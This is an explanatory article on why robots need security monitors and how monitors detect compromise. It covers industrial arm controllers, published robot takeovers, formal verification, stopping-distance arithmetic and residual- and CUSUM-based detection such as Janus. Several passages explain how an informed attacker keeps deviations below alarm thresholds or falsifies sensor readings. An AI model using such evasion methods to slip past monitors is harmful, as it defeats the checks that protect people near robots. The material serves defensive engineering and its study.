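# Monitors for secure robots: why they are needed and how they detect compromise

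## What a compromised robot is and what a monitor does

A robot is compromised when an attacker controls some of the software, data or instructions that determine what it does. A monitor is a component that observes the robot and raises an alarm or intervenes when signs of compromise appear. Work on monitors draws from computer security, which took up the problem of hostile users when people began sharing computers in the 1960s, and from control engineering, which develops ways to detect failing motors and sensors.

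For decades factory robots had no outside connections, and their builders put reliability and safety ahead of security. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) explains that newer robots take their orders from production software, a fleet manager or a cloud service, so anyone who breaks into those channels can reach a machine that moves. Many of the functions that keep these robots from hurting people can also be attacked remotely, and safety rules at the time did not require security measures.

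### One command through an industrial arm

Industrial arms are a good first example because the big manufacturers all use the same architecture. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues found this when they compared the product lines of five makers in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. The central part is the controller, which consists of the computer and software that turn a task and sensor readings into motor commands.

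Suppose a program contains an instruction to turn the first joint 30 degrees to the left. A programmer wrote it in a simulator, or recorded it by steering the arm into position with the teach pendant, a hand-held unit with a screen, a joystick and buttons. The controller's main computer reads the instruction, turns it into a path and works out where every joint should be at each instant. In *Janus*, Longari, Jannone and colleagues call this part the high-level controller and describe it as open-loop, meaning that it issues targets and another computer makes the joints follow them.

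That other computer is the axis computer, or low-level controller. Over and over, it reads the joint's angle from a sensor, subtracts it from the target and sets the drive signal from the difference. Arms commonly use a PID rule for this, whose terms respond to the present error *e*, its accumulated past and its rate of change:

drive signal = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

The three K values are settings tuned for that model of arm. A drive unit powers the motor accordingly, the joint turns, the sensor measures the new angle, and the cycle repeats. A separate safety board, made mostly of relays and simple circuits that users cannot reprogram, stops the robot when someone presses the emergency stop or a dangerous condition occurs.

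An attacker could sit at almost any point along the way.

| Place in the chain | What an attacker there changes | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Task program | The work itself: positions, order, tool actions | Everything below, which carries out the altered program correctly |
| Main computer | The targets for each joint | The loop, which tracks the wrong targets accurately |
| Axis computer: settings | How closely and smoothly the joints follow | The program and the targets |
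| Axis computer: input from sensors | The angle from which the loop works | The reported error, close to zero |
| Axis computer: output to drives | The drive signal, after a correct calculation | The calculation |
| Teach pendant display | What the operator believes | The program and the motion |

Altered sensor input is the least intuitive of these. If the target is 30 degrees and the attacker's code reports every angle one degree too low, the loop turns the joint until the reported angle is 30, when the joint is actually at 31. The error *e* is then zero, so an alarm that relies on *e* does not go off, and the axis computer's own log records a perfect movement.

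When Quarta and colleagues changed the tuning of a single joint on an ABB arm, the tool strayed from its straight path by less than 2 mm, which is enough to destroy the workpiece in some machining jobs. They also found that the main computer was the most exposed part of the controller and that the other internal parts accepted its messages without checks, so an intruder who took over the main computer could control the whole controller.

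Other robots have a longer chain from instruction to motion. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, describes how a robot that takes its task from an AI service in the cloud has an instruction in words turned into a structured command, and then into motion. This chain still ends with the controller, which the survey describes as the boundary between computing and physical action. A compromised controller can distort movement while the AI's reasoning appears sound.

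### Faults and attackers

A fault can produce the same motion as an attack. *From bits to atoms* notes that controller failures, delayed messages and degraded sensors can all make a robot move unsafely without any malice. To detect attacks, Longari and colleagues used a method that De Luca and Mattone had proposed for detecting failed actuators. The method works for both because its equations treat both as an extra torque on the joints.

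Unlike a fault, an attacker can adapt to the detector. A bearing wears at the same pace whatever the alarm level, but an attacker may find out that level, keep every deviation below it and choose when to attack. Zhu and colleagues observe that sophisticated intruders stay hidden for long periods and learn how a system is set up. In tests by Longari and colleagues, the hardest attacks to detect were those that drifted slowly away from the expected path, and an informed attacker would presumably start with those.

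A detector that catches 99 of 100 known kinds of motor failure may be good enough for a factory if the last kind rarely happens by accident, but it isn't good enough against an attacker, who will choose that kind. An attacker can also falsify several things together, such as the arm's mode of operation and the display that should have warned the operator. Independent parts seldom fail by accident in a combination that hides the problem this way.

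Computer designers made this mistake long before robot designers did. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, complained that the makers of commercial computers had assumed every violation was an accident, so their controls guarded against errors and little else. The companion volume, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, argues that an operating system is not secure just because it shields users from one another's buggy programs. A buggy program does not search for gaps in that protection, as an attacker does.

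Many attackers are less careful than this, and a monitor often cannot tell sabotage from wear by motion alone. A false alarm is one that goes off when the robot is not compromised, so an alarm over a worn gear counts as false, even if it is useful to the maintenance crew.

### Prevention, detection, response and what they rest on

Prevention keeps attackers out with passwords, separated networks and controllers that reject software without a valid signature. Detection finds attackers who get in anyway. Response is what happens after the alarm, and without it detection only records the damage. The response is often a move to a safe state, such as a controlled stop, in which the robot can do little harm. But attackers can exploit a response too. Quarta and colleagues note that someone who keeps disturbing an arm's calibration can make a controller that detects the disturbance stop the arm repeatedly,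 which halts production without breaking anything.

Every such defence relies on a trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A part is called "trusted" because the claim depends on it, whether or not the part deserves confidence.

Longari and colleagues built a monitor that runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory and code ordinary software cannot read or change. The monitor therefore keeps working even if an attacker controls the rest of the axis computer's software. It covers attacks on that computer's settings, input code and output code, but it depends on accurate sensor readings, working actuators and correct targets from the high-level controller. If an attacker rewrites the task program, the arm follows the malicious targets and the monitor finds no mismatch. Longari and colleagues acknowledge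 this limit and suggest protecting the high-level controller by other means, or recomputing its output in a simulation and comparing the result with the actual output.

### The reference monitor

The classic requirements for a security mechanism come from the same Air Force study. Anderson and his panel were worried about shared computers on which only some users held security clearances. They proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. They required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete. A later passage says a proof of security must also show that nobody can circumvent the monitor, and modern accounts often list this as a fourth requirement.

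The panel then compared a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, with the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not always apply. The operating system could not serve as the check itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

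On a robot, the monitor guards access to the motors. "Always invoked" therefore means that it checks every motor command in every state of the machine, including automatic production, manual mode at reduced and full speed, start-up, calibration and repair. If service technicians were exempt, anyone who could pose as one could bypass the check.

A check cannot be bypassed if every command to the motors has to pass through it. A check in the main computer cannot stop a command that reaches the axis computer from somewhere else, and in the arm that Quarta and colleagues examined, those two computers communicated over standard Ethernet. Moving the check closer to the drive unit leaves fewer ways around it, but also gives it less information, because the data available there are currents and angles, with no record of the intended task.

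The monitor's alarm level, list of permitted commands, model of the arm and update procedure must be protected from tampering along with its program code, because changing any one of them may be enough to defeat the monitor. Zhu and colleagues report that after a single change to the program in its safety controller, a mobile robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them.

Simple monitors, such as the relay-based safety board, are easier to keep small. Comparing a joint's speed with a limit takes a few lines of code. Predicting the arm's motion from a physical model takes much more, and a trained neural network may be impossible to test exhaustively. If a monitor gets its readings through the robot's operating system, that operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base, and someone has to check it too.

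The concept transfers imperfectly to robots. A reference monitor checks whether a program is allowed to do something, which is usually enough to protect a file. But a robot arm's 30-degree turn can break no rule and be harmless at one moment, then dangerous a minute later when someone is standing in the way. *From bits to atoms* describes such commands, which pass the local software checks but are unsafe in their timing or physical effect. Anderson also left physical security out of the concept and assumed that the hardware works properly. Both choices are risky for a mobile robot with an exposed USB port in a public corridor.

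### Approving each action, or watching for trouble

A reference monitor must approve each action before it happens. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) applies this idea to commands for actuators, the motors and other parts that move a machine. Its drone example has five commands to check. One sets the frequency of the motor signal, and the other four set the pulse length for each of the four motors. A checking function tests whether each value is within the range the control rule allows. An attack that tries to freeze the propellers in flight produces values outside that range, and the check catches them. The paper's robot arm has four operations (pick, move, drop and reset).

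When a monitor must approve each command before the robot carries it out, a refused command does no harm. But somebody has to write down in advance what the robot may do. Longari and colleagues object to an earlier framework of this type, Contego-TEE, because fixed conditions are feasible for a simple machine with one task but become unwieldy as the system grows. The robot also has to wait for approval of every command, so a slow monitor slows the robot, and if the monitor crashes, the robot stops or runs unchecked.

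The alternative is to let the robot act, watch it, and raise an alarm if something goes wrong. Anderson also sketched this approach, called it security surveillance, and used a term from control engineering to describe it as a servomechanism that keeps continuous control over the security state of a system. The arm monitor in a trusted execution environment takes this approach. It computes a residual, the difference between what a model of the robot predicts and what the sensors measure, and triggers an emergency stop when the residual reaches a threshold. It doesn't need a list of forbidden movements. But friction and other disturbances keep the residual above zero even on a healthy arm, so a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one lets an attacker cause larger deviations without triggering the stop.

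The detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the monitor's alarm, and the robot keeps moving during it. If the delay is a tenth of a second, a tool travelling at one metre per second moves ten centimetres before braking begins. A delay of a minute would hardly matter for an attack that spoils welds over several weeks, but it would be too long to prevent harm from one that swings the arm at a person.

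Many practical designs will need both kinds of monitor, and some methods can serve either purpose. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) proposes using runtime verification, which checks a program against formal rules while it runs, to monitor and enforce how the parts of a robotic system communicate. An attacker can bypass a watching monitor by falsifying what it measures or cutting the line that carries its alarm, but needs another route to the motors to bypass an approving monitor.

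In 1972, Anderson listed the problems of surveillance as what to detect, how to detect it, how to analyse the data, what to do about an incident, and how to keep anyone from bypassing the system. Anyone who proposes a monitor for a robot should answer three questions. The first is what the monitor observes, which could be the robot's motion, the power its motors draw, the messages between its computers, the software itself, or the instructions that set the task. The monitor will miss any attack that leaves no trace in the signal it observes. The second is how it decides that something is wrong, including who set the threshold and on what data. The third is why an attacker who already controls part of the robot can't defeat the monitor by rewriting its code, feeding it false readings, or stopping the alarm from reaching the power switch.

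## Why prevention is not enough

The case for putting a monitor on a robot starts from the expectation that prevention will sometimes fail. It has four premises:

1. Some attacks on connected robots will succeed.
2. Nobody can trust a compromised robot's own reports.
3. Safety functions that run in the controller's software fall with it.
4. Physical harm takes time, so early detection can prevent some of it.

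A secure robot needs a monitor the attacker does not control, because some attacks succeed, and a compromised robot may then report inaccurately and lose its safety functions. An alarm from the monitor can help if it comes before the harm does. The evidence for this argument is uneven. Researchers have taken over many robots, but they have published much less about what happens to the safety functions afterwards.

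### Attacks that worked

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an account of how he took full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate attack routes. One works from the robot's network, and the other from Bluetooth range, without pairing. Both give the attacker control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker, as described by the Russian magazine Xakep. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed that a G1 under his control could attack another G1 nearby, but he tested this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

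The Bluetooth route depended on a mistake outside the robot. Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), Unitree added the check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The flaws in the robot's own software took longer to address. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not find a firmware version confirmed to fix them. In Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. He has not checked the fix himself, and owners still have to install it.

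This was the second takeover of Unitree robots through their Bluetooth set-up feature in a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported a flaw in September 2025 that affected two humanoids and two four-legged models and could spread from robot to robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), who had broken into Unitree's robots, audited the G1 in *Cybersecurity AI* and called its security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They were perhaps generous, since their comparison table credits the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets, while the same paper describes keys that every unit shares. Still, if the G1 is among the better-secured commercial robots, the rest have serious security problems.

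Industrial arms have the same kind of problem. In 2026 Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work alongside people, patched a flaw that could let an intruder take over the controller without a password. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, the owner must have switched on a particular remote-control service, and the attacker must be able to reach it over the network. A compromised office computer on the factory network could provide that access. The security company IOActive examined robots in 2017 and recommended encryption, authentication and secure default settings. When it later examined three consumer robots, none had any of these (IOActive, 2026).

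A new database gives a wider view. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 with help from the security firm VicOne. It collects publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis:

| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws of all kinds that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
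| Robot flaws that need only a network connection, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could have serious physical safety effects, in the group's own judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix. The robot figure may somewhat understate how many flaws were fixed, because a maker can fix a flaw without announcing it. The counts also don't measure how likely a given robot is to be attacked, since they cover only flaws that were found and published.

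Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers breaking into robots they owned or had permission to test. TechRadar reports no known criminal use of the Universal Robots flaw. The premise that some attacks will succeed is therefore partly a forecast that someone with bad intentions will eventually use one of these flaws, many of which stay open for months. Laflamme needed about three months to break into the G1, which is little effort for a company's competitor or a government. The effort required is likely to fall, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that AI systems' performance on its cyber tasks had risen above the earlier trend.

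### Could verified software keep attackers out?

The best objection is that these robots ran badly built software, and engineers know how to build better. Their strongest method is formal verification. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code does this for every input, not just the many they could test.

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls which of them may communicate. The proof, which Klein and colleagues published in 2009, covers about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. That is a lot of work per line, but seL4 meets Anderson's old demand for a mechanism small enough to verify.

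DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried the approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its teams used seL4 and other verified parts to rebuild the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional attackers had taken over the original quadcopter but failed to take over the rebuilt one, even with its source code and six weeks to study it. On the helicopter, DARPA gave the attackers full control of the part of the system that ran the camera, but they could not reach the flight controls from there.

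This is a serious case for prevention, and robot makers should take more notice of it. A verified kernel would probably have contained much of the damage in UniBLEed, because an attacker who broke into the Bluetooth program would have controlled little beyond that program, and not the motors.

But a proof guarantees only the stated properties, and only if its assumptions hold. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found one program supervising 26 others, which handle tasks such as walking, speech and updates, all running on Linux. A verified kernel could isolate these programs from each other, but the one that drives the motors would still be large, and anyone who took it over would control the robot.

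Some attacks also leave the robot's software intact. In 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 found that he could take the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. Those vacuums carried out the commands because they arrived through the proper channel with a certificate the cloud accepted, so verifying the firmware would not have stopped the attack. Shark's maker fixed the permissions in its cloud in July 2026, and the robots needed no update. Verifying firmware also doesn't stop an attacker who steals an operator's password, or who hijacks a robot that follows spoken or written instructions by giving it new ones.

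Verification makes successful attacks rarer and less damaging. It helps less when the weak point is outside the code that is practical to verify, and for robots the weak point is often a cloud account. Verification also helps monitors, because a verified kernel like seL4 is a good place to run one.

### What the operator sees

An attacker who gains full control of a robot's software can also control what the operator sees. That software produces everything on the operator's screen, including the battery level, position, running programs and perhaps a green light, so the attacker can make it report anything. For example, the teach pendant of an industrial arm can be made to show false information.

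Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, had a related flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, warned that someone with a modified control app could join a live session alongside the real operator without being noticed. The operator might then not know who was driving the robot. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE listed no fix.

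The 2025 audit of the G1 gives weaker evidence on this point, though people often cite it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded the robot's outgoing data for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, without notifying its operator, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing battery readings, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of which functions were on. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer account of the same work, places the receiving servers in China.

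The recording lasted ten minutes and the reports are five minutes apart, so the researchers can have seen only two or three of them. They also found internal channels that carry sound, video and laser scans of the surroundings, and argue that someone could use them for surveillance. But they state that their inspection was too limited to confirm that the robot sent any of this data out, a caveat that press accounts tend to leave out. Piacente (2026) writes in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente hackeados* that some police departments already use the G1 and that Unitree stopped answering the researchers after an initial reply.

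The audit shows that an owner can run a robot for months without the robot reporting what it sends or to whom. The maker had set this robot up that way and no outsider had broken in, so the audit is not an example of a compromised robot giving false reports. But an attacker could take advantage of the same lack of reporting.

An attacker who compromises a robot might falsify some readings and leave others, such as the battery level, unchanged. The operator can't tell which readings are true using the robot's software alone. To check them, the operator needs something the attacker can't rewrite, such as a camera on the wall, a current sensor on the motor cable or a protected part of the processor. Another machine could also send questions to the robot and require correct answers within a fixed time.

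### Safety functions in the controller

Many robots contain software that slows them near people or stops them after a collision. This software doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who controls the computer it runs on. Laflamme thinks someone who took over a G1 could, among other things, switch off collision detection and other safety checks. He points out that the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and could hurt a child if it ran into one.

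Paganini quotes this but does not report that Laflamme tried it. So for humanoids, the premise rests mainly on the fact that an intruder with full privileges can change or stop any program on the machine. The evidence for other robots is more direct. In Zhu and colleagues' report, the mobile robot that no longer stopped for obstacles had a separate safety controller. Putting safety on its own computer is therefore not enough if an attacker can reprogram that computer too.

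Relays and circuits that nobody can reprogram are a clear exception to this premise, because an attacker who compromises the controller does not also compromise them. An obvious suggestion is therefore to set the robot's maximum speed and force in such hardware and do without monitors.

For many robots this would be the best single measure. The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 50 kg robot at 3 m/s carries

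½ × 50 × 3² = 225 joules,

about as much as a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 3.3 metres. At 0.5 m/s the same robot carries 6.25 joules. How much of this reaches a person depends on where the robot hits and whether the person can move away, but a factor of 36 covers many differences of that sort.

A robot limited to 0.5 m/s takes 20 seconds to cross a ten-metre hall, compared with just over three seconds at 3 m/s, so a warehouse operator will not want the lower limit everywhere. The natural compromise is to allow the higher speed only when nobody is near. The limit then depends on a sensor and the software that interprets its readings, and both need protection.

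A robot can also do plenty of harm within low limits. A slow robot can push someone at the top of a staircase, pour boiling water in the wrong place or unlock the door for a stranger. The arm that Quarta and colleagues retuned would have stayed within any reasonable speed limit. A fixed limit doesn't account for what the robot is holding or who is beside it.

A circuit that cuts the power when a robot exceeds a speed limit is a very simple monitor, and it works because the attacker does not control it. People who favour fixed limits therefore accept that robots need monitors, but disagree about how elaborate the monitors have to be. They may well be right that a fixed limit is enough for a slow robot with one task behind a fence. The case for a more elaborate monitor gets stronger as the robot becomes faster, works closer to people and takes on more kinds of tasks.

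### How much time there is to stop

A robot that has started to move dangerously covers some distance before anything slows it, and then some more while it brakes. If it moves at constant speed until the brakes come on,

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The delay before braking includes the monitor's detection delay and the time the signal takes to reach the brakes. A robot moving at 3 m/s that can slow down by 3 m/s every second needs 3² / (2 × 3) = 1.5 metres to brake. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.3 metres, for a total of 1.8 metres, while a delay of 2 seconds adds 6 metres, for a total of 7.5 metres.

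| Delay before braking | Stopping distance at 1 m/s | Stopping distance at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.27 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.67 m | 3.0 m |
| 1 s | 1.17 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 s | 2.17 m | 7.5 m |

A designer can also use the formula to calculate how long the monitor may take. If the nearest person is 5 metres away and the robot is moving at 3 m/s, the monitor has (5 − 1.5) / 3, or about 1.2 seconds. If the person is 1 metre away, no monitor is fast enough, because the robot needs 1.5 metres to brake. At 1 m/s, the monitor would have about 0.8 seconds at that distance. Speed limits therefore complement monitors by giving them more time to respond.

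An alarm that comes too late to prevent a collision can still reduce its severity. If the 50 kg robot is moving at 3 m/s towards a person 1.8 metres away, a delay of 0.1 seconds leaves it just enough room to stop. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it hits the person at 1.9 m/s with 90 joules of kinetic energy. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it hits the person before it begins to brake, with all 225 joules.

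These figures assume a robot that is already at full speed. The monitor has slightly more time if the robot starts from a standstill. If the attacker accelerates the robot by 3 m/s every second and the monitor then brakes equally hard, the total distance travelled in metres is three times the square of the delay in seconds. That gives 0.75 metres for a delay of half a second and 3 metres for a delay of one second.

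The calculation also assumes that the monitor can trigger the brakes, that they work as well as usual, and that stopping is safe. A legged robot that loses power may fall over. IOActive tested a window-cleaning robot and found that an attacker could switch off its suction motors while it was working, after which only a tether could keep it from falling.

A robot that has to cross a room to hurt someone leaves more time to detect an attack than an arm with someone's hand already next to it. But a monitor that watches the software as well as the joints can sometimes detect an attack before the robot moves. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack went through several steps before he controlled the motors, and one of them made the robot join an unfamiliar wireless network. A monitor that noticed this could have raised an alarm while the robot was still standing there. If an intruder explores the system for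 weeks before moving anything, the monitor has weeks to find them.

### One more thing to attack

A monitor adds code, connections and a way to stop the robot, and an attacker may be able to use all three. Security products have flaws too. One of the Vision 60 flaws let anyone on the robot's internal wireless network send commands, including the emergency stop. An attacker who can trigger the stop can halt production, as Quarta and colleagues warned. False alarms can also halt it.

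This objection is right about many possible monitors. If the monitor takes its updates from the same cloud account as the robot, uses the same keys, or runs as an ordinary program on the same computer, then one break-in defeats both, and the owner is left with a second system to maintain and a false sense of security. The keys described in the 2025 audit were the same in every G1, so a monitor that relied on them would not have protected any unit.

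The objection is much weaker if the monitor can do very little. Suppose it only reads sensors, accepts no commands over the network, and has a single output that brings the robot to a controlled stop. An attacker who takes over this monitor can trigger that stop or block it, but cannot steer the robot. To hurt someone with the robot, the attacker still has to break into the controller, and must also disable the monitor by a different route. The owner accepts some added risk of stoppages in exchange for a lower risk of injury.

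Near people this is usually a good trade. It is less clear for a robot holding up a patient, or for an arm behind a fence where a stop costs thousands and a collision only dents a bumper. The owner of such an arm might reasonably have the monitor raise an alarm and let a person decide whether to stop. In either case the argument requires a monitor that is harder to take over than the robot, and a manual that describes the monitor as "independent" is not evidence of that.

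### Attacks without movement

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that a robot needs a monitor, not that having one makes it secure. Someone still has to repair the flaw, remove the intruder and replace the stolen keys, or the same attack will work again after the restart. The argument also doesn't establish whether a good enough monitor exists for a given robot.

Spying is the clearest example of an attack that a monitor may miss, because a robot can record a meeting while standing still. A robot can also attack other computers without moving. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on the G1's own processor, where it looked for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud service and prepared attacks that the researchers did not carry out. None of this required the robot to move, so a monitor that compares predicted and measured joint angles would have found no difference between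 them.

Watching the network helps only to a point. Someone outside the robot could have noticed regular connections to an unexpected address, but to read the contents, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to intercept the data inside the robot, before encryption. They give a rate of about one megabit per second to the main server, while a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes averages only about 120 bits per second. The higher figure may be a brief peak, or the connection may have carried something else. Someone monitoring the network would face the same uncertainty.

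A monitor can flag this traffic only if somebody has decided that it is wrong. The robot's maker had configured these reports itself, so a monitor from the same maker would presumably have treated them as normal.

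## Detecting compromise from the robot's motion

An attacker who controls a robot's software can falsify every number on the operator's screen, but can't change how much torque it takes to lift a steel arm. Motion monitors therefore check what Akowuah and Kong call a physical invariant, a property that always holds because physical laws limit how a system can change. If a robot's sensors report motion that its weight, motors and commands could not have produced, then the readings are false, something other than the commands is driving the motors, or the robot is broken.

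The check has five steps, which the monitor repeats many times a second:

1. A model of the robot predicts what should happen, given the robot's orders and its present state.
2. Sensors measure what does happen.
3. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the measurement, which gives the residual.
4. A filter smooths the residual, so that a single jolt or noisy reading counts for less.
5. The monitor compares the result with the threshold and raises an alarm if the result is higher.

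For example, a model may predict that a joint needs 20 newton metres (Nm) of torque to hold up its load, while the motor is producing 26 Nm. (One newton metre is about the twist from a 100-gram weight at the end of a one-metre stick.) The residual is 6 Nm. An attacker may have caused it, but cold grease or a workpiece heavier than the one in the model could also have done so.

### The arm's equation of motion

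Janus, the monitor for industrial arms that Longari and colleagues published in 2024, starts from the textbook equation for a robot arm:

M(q)·a + C(q, v)·v + g(q) = u + τ

Here q, v and a are the angles, speeds and accelerations of the joints. M(q) is the arm's inertia, which depends on its pose because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. C(q, v)·v covers the forces that moving joints exert on one another, and g(q) is the pull of gravity. On the right, u is the torque the motors should be supplying, and τ is any torque the model doesn't account for. In an ideal, healthy arm, τ is zero.

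Solving for τ by measuring everything else requires the joint's acceleration, and calculating acceleration from measured speeds magnifies their errors. If the difference between two speed readings a millisecond apart is off by 0.01 radians per second, the calculated acceleration is off by 10 radians per second squared.

The method that Longari and colleagues took from De Luca and Mattone avoids this by using the arm's momentum, p = M(q)·v, which requires only angles and speeds. Combining this definition with the equation of motion gives

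dp/dt = u + τ + Cᵀ(q, v)·v − g(q)

where Cᵀ is the matrix C with its rows and columns swapped. The monitor knows every term on the right except τ. It adds up the known terms over time to work out how much momentum the arm should have gained, and compares this with the momentum the arm has:

r(t) = K · [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (u + Cᵀ·v − g + r) ds ]

The integral runs from time 0 to time t, and K is a setting called the gain. Differentiating this formula and inserting the expression for dp/dt makes the terms for gravity, motor torque and joint motion cancel, which leaves

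dr/dt = K · (τ − r)

The residual r therefore rises when it is below the unexplained torque τ and falls when it is above τ. It follows τ with a delay that shortens as K increases, so the monitor can estimate τ without measuring it. An arm with several joints has one residual per joint, and Janus combines them into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

Whether the monitor can detect a tampered controller depends on where it gets u. A malicious command makes the motor produce a malicious torque, and the arm then moves just as that torque should make it move. If the monitor took u from the motor current, it would find nothing unexplained and would react only to outside forces, such as a collision. To detect tampering, it needs the torque that the genuine task requires. Longari and colleagues describe the residual as the gap between the torque the motors absorb and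 the torque they should absorb to follow the intended path. They are less clear about the source of u, writing that it comes from the axis computer, which is the part under attack, and later that current and position sensors can supply it.

### A worked example with one joint

Take a single joint with no noise or friction, a gain K of 10 per second and a threshold of 1 Nm. At time zero an attacker adds an unexplained torque of 5 Nm. Solving the equation for r gives

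r(t) = τ · (1 − e^(−K·t)) = 5 · (1 − e^(−10·t))

The alarm goes off when r reaches 1 Nm, which happens at

t = (1/K) · ln( τ / (τ − threshold) ) = (1/10) · ln(5/4) ≈ 0.022 seconds

Smaller torques take longer to detect. An added torque of 2 Nm triggers the alarm after 0.07 seconds, and one of 1.1 Nm triggers it after 0.24 seconds. A torque of 0.9 Nm never triggers it, because the residual levels off near 0.9, below the alarm threshold.

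With K raised to 100, the monitor would detect the 5 Nm attack in about 0.002 seconds, but it would still miss one of 0.9 Nm, since K affects only how fast the residual reaches its final value. A higher K also lets more sensor noise through, so the designer may have to raise the threshold.

### Adding up small deviations

A plain threshold treats every reading separately, so a residual of 0.9 Nm that lasts an hour counts for no more than one that lasts an instant. The cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM, keeps a running total S instead. At every reading, the monitor adds the size of the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance b, and sets S to zero if the result is negative:

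new S = max(0, old S + r − b)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose the monitor takes ten readings a second, with b = 0.5 and h = 2. A steady residual of 0.9 Nm adds 0.4 to S each time, so S passes 2 at the sixth reading, after 0.6 seconds. The plain threshold of 1 Nm would have missed this attack.

The test also copes better with brief disturbances. If a healthy joint sticks for a moment and the residual jumps to 1.5 Nm for one reading, a plain threshold of 1 Nm produces a false alarm. In the cumulative-sum test S rises by 1, and the normal readings that follow bring it down again. Raising h makes false alarms rarer still, but it also gives a real attack more time:

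| Limit h | Delay for a steady residual of 0.9 Nm | Consecutive readings of 1.5 Nm that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 s | 3 |
| 4 | 1.1 s | 5 |
| 8 | 2.1 s | 9 |

The allowance b has to be larger than the average residual of a healthy robot, or S will climb until it sets off a false alarm. An attacker who knows b can hold the residual at 0.5 Nm forever without setting off the alarm, which is half of what the plain threshold allowed. The attacker can also apply a strong torque very briefly, since a single reading of 2.4 Nm brings S to only 1.9. A designer can cover that case by running a plain threshold alongside the test.

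### Janus on a simulated arm

Longari and colleagues tested Janus on a simulated arm with two joints and two links, each link one metre long and weighing 50 kg. The arm followed four ten-second paths based on common factory jobs: a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shape. On every path, the researchers tampered with the controller's settings, its input from the sensors, or its output to the motors.

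They also compared three forms of the residual: the plain residual, a version passed through a low-pass filter to remove rapid oscillations, and a running total calculated as the square root of the accumulated squared residual. Unlike the cumulative-sum test, the running total subtracts no allowance, so it can only grow.

| Tampering | Time to alarm | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
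| Noise or a fixed offset on the position input | 0.01–0.08 s | 2.26 mm |
| Noise on the output | 0.01–0.83 s | 4.78 mm |
| Constant torque in place of the calculated one | 0.09–0.39 s | 51.99 mm |
| Altered settings, on the square and S-shape | 0.06–0.13 s | 3.12 mm |
| Altered settings, on the line and triangle | 0.22–9.38 s, or no alarm | 88.47 mm |
| Position input that drifts steadily | 0.06–2.62 s, or no alarm | 280.80 mm |

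Janus detected most abrupt changes within hundredths or tenths of a second. Noise on the position input was especially easy to detect because the controller repeatedly responded with short bursts of torque. Altered settings were harder to detect on the straight line, where the joints move more slowly.

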